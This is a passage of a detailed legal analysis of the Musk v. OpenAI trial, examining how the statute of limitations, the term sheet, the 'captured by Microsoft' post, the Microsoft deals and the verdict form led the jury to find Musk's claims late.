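Three months later Musk dropped his fraud claims, so the judge's fullest reasoning on timing no longer applied to any claim in the trial. Of the three claims that reached the jury, she had ruled on the timing of only one, unjust enrichment. OpenAI had attacked the trust claim on other grounds, and the dispute over the Microsoft claim was about what Microsoft knew. The Daily Journal reports that the judge twice treated timing as a factual dispute for the jury, which is broadly right, though neither ruling covered the timing of the trust claim. OpenAI could still argue at trial that the trust claim was filed too late, because a defendant does not give up a defense by leaving it out of a summary judgment motion.

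Only part of her reasoning on fraud applies to the trust claim. The 2017 date does not apply, because OpenAI had no for-profit arm then and so had not yet committed the alleged breach.

The 2019 documents are more damaging to the trust claim than to the fraud claim. To discover the fraud, Musk had to find out what Altman and Brockman had privately intended in 2017, and the best evidence was in Brockman's notes, which he could not see until he sued. For a breach of trust, he had to find out what OpenAI was doing with its assets, and a term sheet for a new for-profit company was at least a strong hint.

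Musk's objection that he was told too little applies to both claims. A donor might accept a small for-profit arm but object to one that takes over the whole staff, and nobody seems to have told Musk in 2019 which kind OpenAI's was. OpenAI would have had a better chance with a timing motion against the trust claim than it had against the fraud claim, but on this evidence the judge would probably have sent the trust claim to trial too.

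### Comparing the January and May rulings

In January the judge found the date open to genuine dispute. In May, after the verdict, she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" that Musk had sued too late, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The two statements are consistent because she was answering different questions.

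| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could a reasonable jury find that Musk sued in time? | Did Musk sue in time? |
| Evidence | Documents and deposition transcripts | Live testimony and trial exhibits |
| Credibility | The judge may not weigh it | The jury weighs it, and so may the judge |
| Claims at issue on timing | Fraud and unjust enrichment | Breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, aiding and abetting |

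If one witness swears that a traffic light was red and another swears that it was green, a judge cannot grant summary judgment to either driver. If the jury then believes the first witness, substantial evidence supports its finding, and the judge was still right to hold a trial. The judge's two rulings in Musk's case would conflict only if she had found in January that Musk discovered his claims in 2023, or had said in May that no reasonable jury could have believed him.

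At summary judgment, a judge generally has to accept a plaintiff's sworn account of what he knew, such as Musk's, unless it is too vague to count. Jurors at trial can watch the plaintiff answer questions and decide not to believe him. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, told the Daily Journal that all the evidence apart from Musk's testimony supported the defendants. Savitt was not neutral, but even if he was right, the January ruling could stand because Musk's testimony was itself evidence. At the January 7 hearing, the judge had said the case was partly about "whether a jury believes the people who will testify", according to The Republic, an Indiana newspaper.

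At trial, the defendants also had stronger evidence on timing than the judge had discussed in January. In September 2020, Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The judge quoted the comment in the background to her order but did not weigh it when considering timing. Local News Matters reported that Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen returned to it repeatedly at trial.

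The jury decided quickly, but observers had thought beforehand that there was much to dispute. On the Friday before deliberations, Swift (2026) wrote in *Jurors in Musk-OpenAI trial in US face tough call* that the jurors would probably have to grapple with two "seemingly improbable assertions" from the testimony. Local News Matters asked three AI chatbots to predict the verdict from the jury instructions, the verdict form and its own 33 articles. Claude and ChatGPT predicted that the jury would find the claims against OpenAI timely, while Perplexity predicted that it would find them late. The reporters warned against giving these answers much weight because the chatbots had not seen the witnesses. A short deliberation would also be expected if the jurors simply did not believe Musk about 2023.

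### Why the jury heard the whole case first

The court could have held a short trial on timing alone. The Republic reported that the judge indicated at the January hearing that she would probably have the jury first decide when the alleged fraud took place, and consider the fraud itself only if Musk had sued in time. But the jurors heard all the evidence on liability before answering any question, although timing came first on their verdict form.

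A separate trial on the statute of limitations would have saved some time. The jury heard hours of testimony about the OpenAI board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023, which had little bearing on what Musk knew before the cutoff dates. But the jury would have needed much of the other evidence anyway. To decide what Musk should have suspected in 2019, jurors needed to know what Altman and Brockman had promised him in 2017, what they told him afterwards and how far he had reason to trust them. Musk, Altman and Brockman would all have had to testify, and might have had to do so again at a second trial on the merits.

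## Weighing what Musk knew and when he knew it

On his second day on the witness stand, Musk answered the timing defense by saying that suspecting someone might steal your car is not the same as finding that someone has. He said he would have sued sooner if he had thought sooner that Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026).

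The comparison fits the law well for 2017, because the time to sue over a breach cannot start before the breach happens. It is harder to apply after March 2019, when OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary, because the question then became when a reasonable person in Musk's position would have investigated whether a breach had occurred.

The cutoff dates were August 5, 2021 for the trust claim, November 14, 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, and August 5, 2022 for unjust enrichment. OpenAI relied almost entirely on events before the first of these dates, and Musk on events after the last.

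### Suspicion and reassurance up to early 2018

OpenAI's lawyers used old emails to show that Musk had never objected to a for-profit as such. A month before OpenAI was incorporated in 2015, he suggested to Altman that an ordinary corporation "with a parallel nonprofit" might work. In 2016 he emailed associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been "the wrong move". Musk dismissed the second email as speculation, according to Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge. In 2017 he had a representative file papers for a for-profit company that the founders never used. He called that year's talks "brainstorming".

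These emails show that Musk knew a for-profit was possible and could imagine one he would accept. They gave him no reason to sue, because nobody had yet done anything with the charity's assets.

The founders fell out in September 2017. Sutskever wrote to Musk that "absolute control is extremely important to you", and Musk threatened to stop his funding. Musk said in his deposition that he had begun to suspect he was being "swindled". At trial he said his co-founders "were frankly not being entirely honest with me" and wanted a for-profit in which they would own as much as possible. OpenAI argued that this suspicion was enough to start the limitations period.

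Musk answered that Altman and Brockman had then reassured him. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar message through Shivon Zilis, a Musk employee who also served on OpenAI's board. That November, Brockman and Sutskever showed Musk plans for raising more donations. As late as January 2018, Brockman told him that OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit". Musk testified in his deposition that he agreed to keep giving once he understood that "the fundamental mission of being a nonprofit open-source company continued".

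Brockman's private notes suggest the reassurances were insincere. In November 2017 he wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if they were setting up a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie". He expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they had not been honest with him. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted these passages at length in its January 2026 order.

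The notes help Musk only indirectly on timing, because he first saw them during the lawsuit. But a juror who believed that Brockman had set out to calm Musk down might have more readily excused Musk for being reassured. Brockman does not seem to have expected Musk to stay calm. He foresaw "a very nasty fight" over any conversion and wrote that Musk was "really not an idiot".

All of this came years before the cutoffs, but with the fraud claims gone, 2017 was a weak date for OpenAI to rely on at trial. The quarrel mattered more as background, because Musk had already suspected his partners of wanting a profit-making company and so had more reason than most donors to read carefully when they sent him the plans for one.

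### The term sheet of August 2018

Musk left the board in February 2018 and turned to AI at Tesla. Messages shown at trial indicate that he gave OpenAI almost no chance against Google's DeepMind, and that he asked Zilis to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to keep information flowing. She sent him updates, including some about the plans for a for-profit. When Savitt pointed out that Musk had not objected, Musk replied that he had no problem with a capped for-profit whose money went to the nonprofit.

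California law generally treats a person as knowing what his agent learned and should have told him. Zilis's role on both sides would have complicated an argument that Musk therefore knew what she had learned, but OpenAI hardly needed that argument because she had told him the news.

On August 31, 2018, Altman sent Musk the four-page term sheet for OpenAI LP, and Musk did not reply. Savitt spent much of his cross-examination on whether Musk had read it. "My testimony is I didn't read the fine print, just the headline," Musk said, according to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI* (2026), which misdates the document to 2017. Savitt then confronted Musk with his deposition, in which Musk had said several times that he did not think he had read the term sheet or looked at it closely.

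The difference between the two answers is small, but Savitt used it to attack Musk's credibility, accusing him in closing arguments of "selective amnesia". His colleague Sarah Eddy challenged the substance of Musk's account. She reminded jurors that Musk had been asked about taking part in the for-profit, had decided not to invest and had later said he would be "supportive in spirit". She asked whether "one of the most sophisticated businessmen in the world" could have read the term sheet to mean that nobody was investing.

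In rebuttal, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo called this a "crazy argument". He said Musk had "one or two other things going on" and was not going to read a document about a company he did not want to invest in. Courthouse News' *Rhetoric, accusations pepper close of Musk-Altman courtroom slugfest* reports both sides' closing arguments on this point.

Molo's explanation is believable as a description of how a busy man treats his email, but it is a weaker answer to the legal test, which also counts what Musk had reason to discover. Musk was still paying OpenAI's rent, had quarreled with the same people over the same subject a year earlier, and had the document in his inbox. By his own account, he read the headline. If he learned from it that OpenAI was creating a company for investors, he had reason to read the other pages.

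The four-page term sheet from 2018 could not have told Musk everything, though. When Molo cross-examined Altman, he went through a series of terms from the Microsoft deals and established that none of them appeared in the term sheet, because OpenAI and Microsoft negotiated them after 2020. This was quite useful against the timing defense, although Lopatto (2026), watching for The Verge, wondered whether it was the best use of Molo's time. Musk could have studied all four pages and still not have learned about the deal he later sued over.

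Altman gave the jury another reason for Musk's lack of interest, a December 2018 email in which Musk put OpenAI's chance of mattering against rivals such as DeepMind at zero percent without a complete overhaul. Altman testified that the words were "burned into my memory" (Quartz, 2026). The email helps explain why Musk might have skimmed the documents. It also fits OpenAI's account of the delay, in which Musk did not complain because he thought there was nothing worth fighting over.

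### The 2019 announcement and Microsoft's first billion

Altman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement of OpenAI LP on March 6, 2019. He wrote that a first round of investment had closed, "led by Reid and Vinod" (presumably the investors Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla), and that the investors understood "they should never expect a profit". Asked about that sentence at trial, Musk said, "I assumed he meant what he said."

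OpenAI published the announcement on March 11. That day, after seeing press coverage, Musk asked Altman to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. In its summary judgment motion, OpenAI treated this as proof that Musk knew the for-profit existed and took care to protect himself "without crying 'fraud' for years".

The request can also support Musk. A man who believes his charity has been stolen would probably ask for more than a correction about his own shareholding. His message fits someone who thought the arrangement was acceptable and did not want people to think he was profiting from it. But it rules out any claim that he had missed the news, and it shows he understood that others had a financial interest.

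Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019, and another $2 billion followed in 2021. The Piedmont Exedra reports that when Savitt suggested Musk had silently accepted both deals, Musk testified that he had no objection to either because Microsoft's returns were capped. In his view, a charity could stay true to its purpose while outside investors earned limited profits from its subsidiary, but a very high cap would amount to no limit at all.

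Savitt then pressed Musk on earlier testimony that OpenAI kept its promise as long as it capped investors' profits. Musk now said that depended on how high the cap was, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). Lopatto and Robertson write that he did not seem clear about the cap on Microsoft's investments.

That exchange hurt Musk's case more than the argument over the fine print did. If the height of the cap separated an acceptable arrangement from a stolen charity, the obvious question from 2019 on was how high the cap was. Musk could have asked Altman in one line, and OpenAI could point out that there was no sign he had. His best excuse is Altman's remark that investors should never expect a profit, which made the cap sound like a formality. That reasonably explains a few months of not asking, but it explains a few years only if nothing else gave him reason to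 doubt the remark.

### "Captured by Microsoft"

Musk made his last payment to OpenAI on September 14, 2020. Eight days later, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have an exclusive license to GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. A Twitter user tagged Musk and complained that OpenAI was meant to democratize the technology. Another suggested renaming OpenAI "ClosedAI". Musk joined in on September 24: "This does seem like the opposite of open. OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

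Russell Cohen, Microsoft's lead lawyer, built a short cross-examination around this post. He had Musk agree that he was "literal" and had previously testified that he "said what he meant". Cohen then showed Musk the thread and asked him to confirm that by September 2020 he fully understood that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. Musk said he had meant it at the time, but Altman had later reassured him. Cohen ended his questioning after Musk confirmed the post and its date.

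In the final part of the cross-examination, Lopatto and Robertson report, Musk said he had told Altman in 2020 that the Microsoft deal made OpenAI look "hypocritical" and that it should at least change its name. Musk testified that he did not sue because Altman "reassured me they were staying on mission".

This is a respectable legal answer if Altman's reply was believable. By Musk's account, Altman told him that OpenAI was still free to release its technology to the public. But it was public knowledge that OpenAI had granted an exclusive license, and Musk understood the implications for openness well enough to call it the opposite of open. A cautious donor would have asked how Altman's reply was consistent with an exclusive license.

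Musk could also have found a change in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. The original committed OpenAI to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In April 2020, five months before Musk's post, OpenAI filed an amended certificate that committed it only to "distribute" the technology for the public benefit. A lawyer whom Musk asked to look into OpenAI that autumn would probably have started with the certificate and noticed the change.

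The post is the hardest piece of evidence for Musk to explain. In 2017 he had suspected what Altman and Brockman might do, and in 2019 he had received other people's documents. In 2020 he said himself, in the present tense, that something had already happened to OpenAI. The post concerned one of the two conditions he said he had attached to his gifts, that OpenAI be open source. He posted it 10 months before the earliest cutoff and almost 14 months before Microsoft's.

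Musk's own evidence against Microsoft further weakened his position. To prove that Microsoft knowingly helped with a breach, he relied on notes of an October 2020 meeting at which Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said he needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". If those notes show that Microsoft knew about a breach in October 2020, the breach had already happened by then, and Nadella seems to have been thinking about it because of Musk's complaints. Musk could hardly argue that Microsoft learned of the breach from him two years before he knew about it himself.

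### How the 2019, 2021 and 2023 deals differed

Molo had to explain to the jury why Musk accepted two Microsoft deals and sued over the third. He said in his closing argument that the first two capped Microsoft's return and involved amounts Musk considered appropriate. The third, he said, differed so much in its size and in the rights it gave Microsoft over OpenAI's technology that Musk considered it "stealing the charity". Local News Matters called this "a delicate subject" for Molo because of the statute of limitations.

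The January order gives the terms, from which the multiples below follow:

| | July 2019 | March 2021 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $1 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Cap on Microsoft's return | $20 billion | $12 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 |
| Cap as a multiple of the investment | 20 | 6 | 6 at first |
| Rights to the technology | Exclusive right to commercialize one model for a year, during which it could not be open source | Wider rights to commercialize | Wider rights again |
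| Computing | Microsoft builds a supercomputer and becomes the only cloud supplier | More capacity | More capacity |

Molo was right about the size of the third investment, which was more than three times the first two combined. Musk told the jury that "at a $10 billion scale" Microsoft could not be making a charitable donation, as *Musk Portrays Altman As Schemer Who Misled Him* reports. But the first billion was plainly not a donation either, since Microsoft received a share of the profits. Eddy also showed the jury documents in which, she said, Musk did not object to raising as much as $10 billion.

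The cap figures are awkward for Musk because the 2019 deal, which he testified was fine, was the most generous of the three relative to the money invested. The 2023 deal also did not simply abolish the cap, though accounts of his case sometimes suggest it did.

The annual increase gives Musk a real argument. If the 20% applies to the whole $60 billion, the first increase adds $12 billion, and the cap doubles in about four years. Microsoft would have to collect more than $12 billion a year to get closer to the cap. A cap that can grow faster than Microsoft's returns does little to limit them, and the first two deals, as the order describes them, had no such feature.

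The first deal already contained the kind of restriction on openness that Musk objected to. OpenAI's nonprofit itself had signed an agreement under which one of its models could not be open source for a year. Musk may not have known this in 2019. By September 2020 he knew about the exclusive license to GPT-3, and the 2021 and 2023 deals extended Microsoft's rights further.

The 2021 deal was the least useful to OpenAI as evidence of what Musk knew. The order does not indicate when he heard of it, and the jury saw no message from him about it comparable to the 2020 post. The deal came five months before the earliest cutoff, and even if he had learned of it at once, it would have added little to what he had already written about Microsoft.

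### The messages of 2022

Musk heard about the third deal before it closed. After news of a possible $10 billion investment, he texted Altman that it felt like a "bait and switch". Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad", and offered to let him buy stock in OpenAI. "Frankly, it felt like a bribe," Musk testified. Emirates 24|7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* dates the exchange to late 2022.

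This text was Musk's best evidence on timing. He wrote it long before he sued, when he had no limitations defense to worry about, and people do not usually complain of a switch they have known about for years. Altman's reply also helped Musk. If Musk had understood the arrangement since 2018, Altman might have been expected to remind him of it, but Altman agreed with him instead.

The exchange doesn't prove that Musk had been unaware until then. He could have known since 2019 that OpenAI had become commercial and still been shocked in 2022 by how commercial it was. "Bait and switch" would describe both the change and its extent. Altman may have expressed sympathy out of tact towards a rich and angry former colleague.

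The texts date from late 2022, a few months after the last cutoff, August 5, 2022. If they mark when Musk first had reason to suspect a wrong, he filed all three claims in time, although the two-year period for unjust enrichment would have run out soon after he sued.

Only one development in the evidence falls between the cutoffs. In February 2022, Altman shared with Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI that aimed, among other things, to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". There is no sign that Musk heard of it then. So although the unjust enrichment claim had a later cutoff than the trust claim, nothing in the extra year could have changed the answer.

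### What the other witnesses added

The dispute over timing was largely between Musk's memory and the documents. The other witnesses mostly provided context. Altman supported OpenAI's account of the 2017 and 2018 talks. In that account, as OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) describes it, Musk at first backed a for-profit that could attract large investments but wanted to control it. Brockman mainly contributed his notes. Nadella's evidence concerned Microsoft's conduct and what it knew, and Zilis mattered mostly because news reached Musk through her.

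Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, showed the jury a summary of about 60 donations that he had helped carry out at Musk's direction. The list has some bearing on timing because it shows how long Musk kept paying. Musk covered OpenAI's rent until September 2020, 18 months after the for-profit was announced. He could argue that he would have stopped sooner if he had believed OpenAI was robbing him. OpenAI could reply that he knew about the for-profit and paid anyway. Both are reasonable readings. The payments ended 10 days before the "captured" post, which appeared the same month. Musk testified that he had stopped because he was "uncomfortable".

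### Musk's case at its strongest

Musk's position is easier to defend on his own understanding of the bargain. He accepted that OpenAI could have a for-profit arm, testifying that it could help the nonprofit but that "it can't become the main thing". On that view, most of OpenAI's documents do not count against him. The term sheet, the draft announcement and the news of Microsoft's first investment all described a for-profit arm with capped returns under a nonprofit's control, which he considered acceptable.

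Musk could not know that the for-profit had become "the main thing" without knowing how high the cap on investors' returns was and that nearly all the intellectual property and staff had moved to it. In January the judge found no evidence that Altman had told him either. Under the cap, the nonprofit would share in the remaining returns only after investors had received more than $250 billion.

The change was also gradual. Musk had reason to be uneasy in 2017 and again in 2020. Each time he complained directly to the people in charge and, by his account, they told him the mission was intact. When the $10 billion deal came, he objected at once. He told the jury, "I don't think I had a basis for filing a lawsuit before I did."

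If Musk had sued in October 2020, OpenAI would almost certainly have answered that its returns were capped, the nonprofit was still in control and nobody had breached anything, and it would have had a decent chance of winning. A rule that pushes donors to sue at the first bad sign produces weak lawsuits against charities that may have done nothing wrong.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded that Musk could have brought the same lawsuit years earlier. He accused it of turning a nonprofit, open-source laboratory into a closed, profit-making company. By the end of 2020, he knew that it had a profit-making company with outside investors, and he had publicly called it the opposite of open. The 2023 deal enlarged complaints he already had. Most of what he still didn't know was detail, which the duty to investigate required him to find out.

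In its public announcement of March 2019, OpenAI stated that the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money and that the new company now employed most of its staff. Musk saw press coverage of the announcement the day it came out. This weakens the argument that OpenAI kept the cap and the staff transfer from him. A donor who thought the height of the cap was decisive could have learned from the announcement that it was very high. But OpenAI did not disclose in the announcement that nearly all the intellectual property had been transferred too.

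Molo's case on the merits made OpenAI's reply easier. He argued that after 2019 Altman and his colleagues treated the nonprofit like a "shell" and moved its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit, according to Michigan Public (2026). That argument is powerful, but it dates the breach to 2019. He also told jurors that a man who takes $1 million from a bank cannot defend himself by pointing out that he left $100 million behind, Bloomberg Government reports. By the same logic, OpenAI's first deal with Microsoft was as much a theft as its third, only smaller. Musk needed early events that were serious enough to show a pattern without giving him a reason to sue, and few events fit that description.

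OpenAI also offered a motive for the delay. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued Musk had known about and supported the for-profit plans, and sued only when OpenAI became a serious competitor to xAI. A motive doesn't start a limitations period, so Musk's motive was legally irrelevant, but it gave jurors another explanation for why his view of OpenAI changed around the end of 2022. Microsoft offered $10 billion around then, but ChatGPT also made OpenAI famous at about the same time.

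The evidence from 2018 and 2019 could reasonably have persuaded a jury either way. The September 2020 post is much harder for Musk to explain, and Cohen ended his closing by telling jurors, "Just remember the tweet." Musk's only real answer to it was a conversation with Altman that he described from memory. Eddy told the jurors that Musk was "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates". That was advocacy, and the 2022 texts do partly corroborate him. But Musk had the burden of proving his own ignorance, and if jurors doubted his account of the conversation with Altman, he had little other evidence to counter the post.

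### What the jurors may have thought

The jurors gave only yes-or-no answers, and none appears to have explained the verdict publicly. They may have disbelieved Musk and concluded that he knew about the breach in 2019 or 2020, or they may have believed him but decided that a reasonable person would have read the term sheet. Individual jurors may have had different dates in mind.

Press accounts often attribute more findings to the jurors than they made. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), citing The New York Times, reported a finding that Musk was aware of the restructuring plans "as early as 2021". The jury made no finding about when he became aware of anything, and the year probably comes from the August 2021 cutoff. WNYC reported that the decision indicated that jurors believed Musk "took note" of the alleged breach more than three years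 before he sued. They may have believed that, but he could also have lost because he should have taken note by then and didn't.

Gerrit De Vynck of The Washington Post, interviewed in PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, linked the verdict to Musk's testimony that he had read only the first page of some documents. This is a sensible guess, given how long Savitt spent on the subject. It is just as plausible that the 2020 post decided the matter, at least for the claim against Microsoft, because Cohen emphasized it. Lopatto wrote after the first day of cross-examination that she was not "buying" Musk's performance and doubted that the jury was. Courthouse News reported that at least one juror nodded slightly during Eddy's closing, but Eddy was then arguing that nobody had made Musk any formal promises, which concerns the merits, not the deadline for suing.

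### The events against the three cutoffs

"Before" means that the event happened before the cutoff, so the claim was late if the event started its limitations period.

| Date | Event | Trust claim (August 5, 2021) | Microsoft claim (November 14, 2021) | Unjust enrichment (August 5, 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 to January 2018 | Musk suspects a swindle; Altman and Brockman reassure him | Before | Before | Before |
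| August 31, 2018 | Altman sends the OpenAI LP term sheet | Before | Before | Before |
| March 11, 2019 | OpenAI announces the for-profit; Musk disclaims any financial interest | Before | Before | Before |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | Before | Before | Before |
| September 14, 2020 | Musk makes his last payment | Before | Before | Before |
| September 24, 2020 | Musk posts that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" | Before | Before | Before |
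| March 2021 | Microsoft invests $2 billion | Before | Before | Before |
| February 2022 | Altman shares a restructuring plan with Microsoft; no sign that Musk knew | After | After | Before |
| Late 2022 | Musk texts Altman about a "bait and switch" | After | After | After |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | After | After | After |

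## Following the verdict form to see why the merits were never reached

After 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses, Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave the nine jurors a verdict form with eight questions. On May 18, 2026, they took less than two hours to agree unanimously on Questions 1 and 3, both of which were about dates. Under the form's instructions, those answers ended their work, so the presiding juror signed the form with the other questions unanswered.

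### The two answers

Chakraborty describes the completed form in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. Question 1 asked whether the statute of limitations barred the trust claim against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's nonprofit. The jurors checked "YES", so they had to skip the part about each defendant's fault and go to Question 3, which asked whether the unjust enrichment claim was also late. That claim covered the same defendants and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company. The jurors checked "YES" again, and because they had answered yes to both questions, they had to skip the rest of the form.

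The panel answered two questions, although the Daily Journal wrote that it "didn't make it past the first question". The unjust enrichment claim needed its own answer because it had a shorter limitations period and a later cutoff date.

The full form probably looked like this:

| Question | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was the trust claim late? | Yes |
| 2 | Did each defendant breach a charitable trust? | Skipped |
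| 3 | Was the unjust enrichment claim late? | Yes |
| 4 | Were the defendants unjustly enriched? | Skipped |
| 5 to 8 | Was the Microsoft claim late? Did Microsoft aid and abet a breach? Did laches apply? Did unclean hands apply? | Skipped |

Chakraborty identifies only Questions 1 and 3 by number. Question 2 must have been about the trust claim, since a yes on Question 1 led jurors past it. The rest is inferred from the total of eight questions, which fits two for each of three claims and one for each of two defenses. A separate timing question for Microsoft is also likely because, when Local News Matters had chatbots fill in the form before the verdict, Claude and ChatGPT both marked the Microsoft claim as late and the claims against OpenAI as timely.

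None of this surprised the lawyers. Three days before the verdict, MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) noted that the opening questions "could short-circuit the rest of the jury's work".

### How one "no" would have changed the path

If the jurors had answered "no" on Question 1, they would have gone on to Question 2 and had to decide whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust and, if so, whether OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had each breached it. The Microsoft claim would also have remained open. This would have happened even if the jurors had still answered "yes" on Question 3.

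The jurors could have found only the second claim late, but that was unlikely. They would normally have had to decide that Musk first had reason to suspect a wrong in the year between the two cutoffs, and almost none of the events in evidence happened that year.

The opposite split, with only the trust claim late, is harder to justify. If Musk had reason to suspect the wrong by August 2021, he still had it in August 2022. The jurors could have reached this result only by tying the two claims to different events. They might have thought that the breach of trust was complete in 2019 but that OpenAI did not keep Musk's money unfairly until the 2023 Microsoft deal. They would then have had to decide whether OpenAI was unjustly enriched, which does not require a trust. So the jury could have ruled for Musk without deciding the main question about the mission.

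If the jury had answered no both times, it could have considered every question on the form. To win, Musk would still have had to prove each claim, overcome the defenses of laches and unclean hands, and persuade the judge, who did not have to follow the jury's verdict.

### Why the Microsoft claim failed

News reports disagree about what happened to the claim against Microsoft. IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* reports that the jury rejected it "on the same grounds" as the others. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors didn't need to decide it. *Musk loses OpenAI court battle after jury finds he waited too long*, a copy of a BBC story on bbctodays.pages.dev, reports that the claim was dismissed "as a matter of law" because of the jury's two findings against Musk.

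The verdict form supports the accounts from Law360 and the BBC. The jurors skipped every question about Microsoft, so they did not find that the claim against it was filed too late. The judge dismissed that claim after the verdict. Microsoft's own law firm, Dechert (2026), gives the same account and credits the jury only with the findings about OpenAI and its founders, though it would have had every reason to advertise a jury finding in its client's favor.

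The aiding and abetting claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the trust claim. The judge had explained the connection in March, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). Microsoft wanted to exclude part of the testimony of Musk's damages expert, who had not separated gains due to Microsoft's own misconduct from those due to OpenAI's. Musk replied that the separation was unnecessary because aiding and abetting makes a defendant liable for someone else's wrong, and the judge agreed. Lawyers call this secondary liability because it depends on a primary wrong by another party.

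That does not fully explain the dismissal, though, because the jury found that Musk sued too late, not that there was no primary wrong. If a trustee empties a family trust and the family misses the deadline for suing him, the theft still happened, and the family may still be able to sue the accountant who helped if the deadline for that claim is later.

The jurors would very probably have found the Microsoft claim late if they had reached it. Its cutoff, in November 2021, came only about three months after the one for the trust claim, so if Musk had reason to know of a breach by August, he also had reason to know of it by November. He could have tried to argue that he did not yet know Microsoft was involved, but he had posted in September 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI.

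The same reasoning shows why the two chatbots' forecasts were odd. If both claims against OpenAI were timely, Musk had no reason to suspect a breach until at least August 2022, so it is hard to see how he could have discovered before November 2021 that Microsoft was helping with it.

### What the jurors left unanswered

The largest open question is whether there was a charitable trust. Local News Matters reports that the judge gave jurors the example of a donation to a hospital for research on a particular disease, which would create one. Musk said he gave his money for the safe development of AI, on an open-source basis, for the benefit of humanity. That purpose is specific in one sense, but it also comes close to describing everything OpenAI was founded to do. A juror who took the hospital example literally could have decided that Musk made a general gift to OpenAI, like a donation to the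 hospital that isn't reserved for particular research.

If there was a trust, the next question was whether anyone had breached it. Musk pointed to the 2023 Microsoft deal, the stakes that insiders received ($30 billion for Brockman and $7 billion for Sutskever), and contracts between OpenAI and companies in which Altman and Brockman had invested heavily. OpenAI's best answer was that its nonprofit is now worth $200 billion, which makes it one of the richest charities in the world. But a charity can grow very rich and still break the terms of a gift, for instance by keeping secret the technology it had agreed to publish. The jurors never had to decide whether to judge OpenAI by its nonprofit's wealth or by whether it had kept to the terms of the gifts.

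In the same pretrial order, the judge let Musk call Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as an expert on the risks of AI and the incentives to build it despite those risks. She ruled that his opinions on these subjects could help the jury decide whether OpenAI had breached its commitments by pursuing profit. She excluded his opinion that unaddressed risks could become catastrophic, partly because it relied on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction.

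The open questions about Microsoft were whether it actually knew of a breach and whether it gave substantial help. Its lawyers said that nobody had told the company of any conditions on Musk's gifts and that its checks before investing had found none. Jay Jurata, one of those lawyers, said in The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that the defense took Nadella through three milestones in the partnership and asked each time whether Musk had called to object. Nadella said no each time, although Musk had his personal number. This is decent evidence that Musk did not complain to Microsoft, but it doesn't show what Microsoft knew from other sources. In January the judge had found "considerable evidence" of Microsoft's knowledge, enough for the claim to go to trial. She had also planned for the jury to decide which of Microsoft's investments, if any, had caused the harm.

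Some of the unanswered questions concerned Musk's own conduct. OpenAI argued that he had unclean hands because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival AI business, according to Law360. It also pleaded laches, which required it to show that Musk's delay was unreasonable and had harmed OpenAI. The statute of limitations requires no proof of harm, so the verdict contains no finding that Musk acted in bad faith or that his delay harmed OpenAI.

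### The "toss-up" of March 2025

Although the jury said nothing about the mission, the judge had written about it twice before trial.

The first time was when Musk asked the judge to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. To get such an order, called a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff generally has to show he is likely to win. Musk relied mostly on emails. In June 2015 Altman had sent him a plan for a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world", and Musk had replied, "Agree on all." He also relied on his September 2017 exchange with Altman.

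In the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the judge for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that, apart from these emails, there was no contract or gift document with terms. She called the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's position that there was no evidence of a commitment. But there was also evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. She concluded that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

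She was much more favorable to Musk about what would follow if a trust did exist. She wrote that stopping a breach would then be in the public interest, and that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit would do "significant and irreparable harm". She offered to hold an early trial on the claim. Quoting these passages without the condition that a trust existed would wrongly suggest that she had condemned the conversion.

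Joseph Grundfest of Stanford took the order to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust", according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). That reading is fair, as long as one adds that there might equally well be no such trust.

### The January 2026 rulings on standing and purpose

The judge decided one of these preliminary questions outright, holding that Musk had standing. Her reasoning in January went further than her 2025 footnote on the issue.

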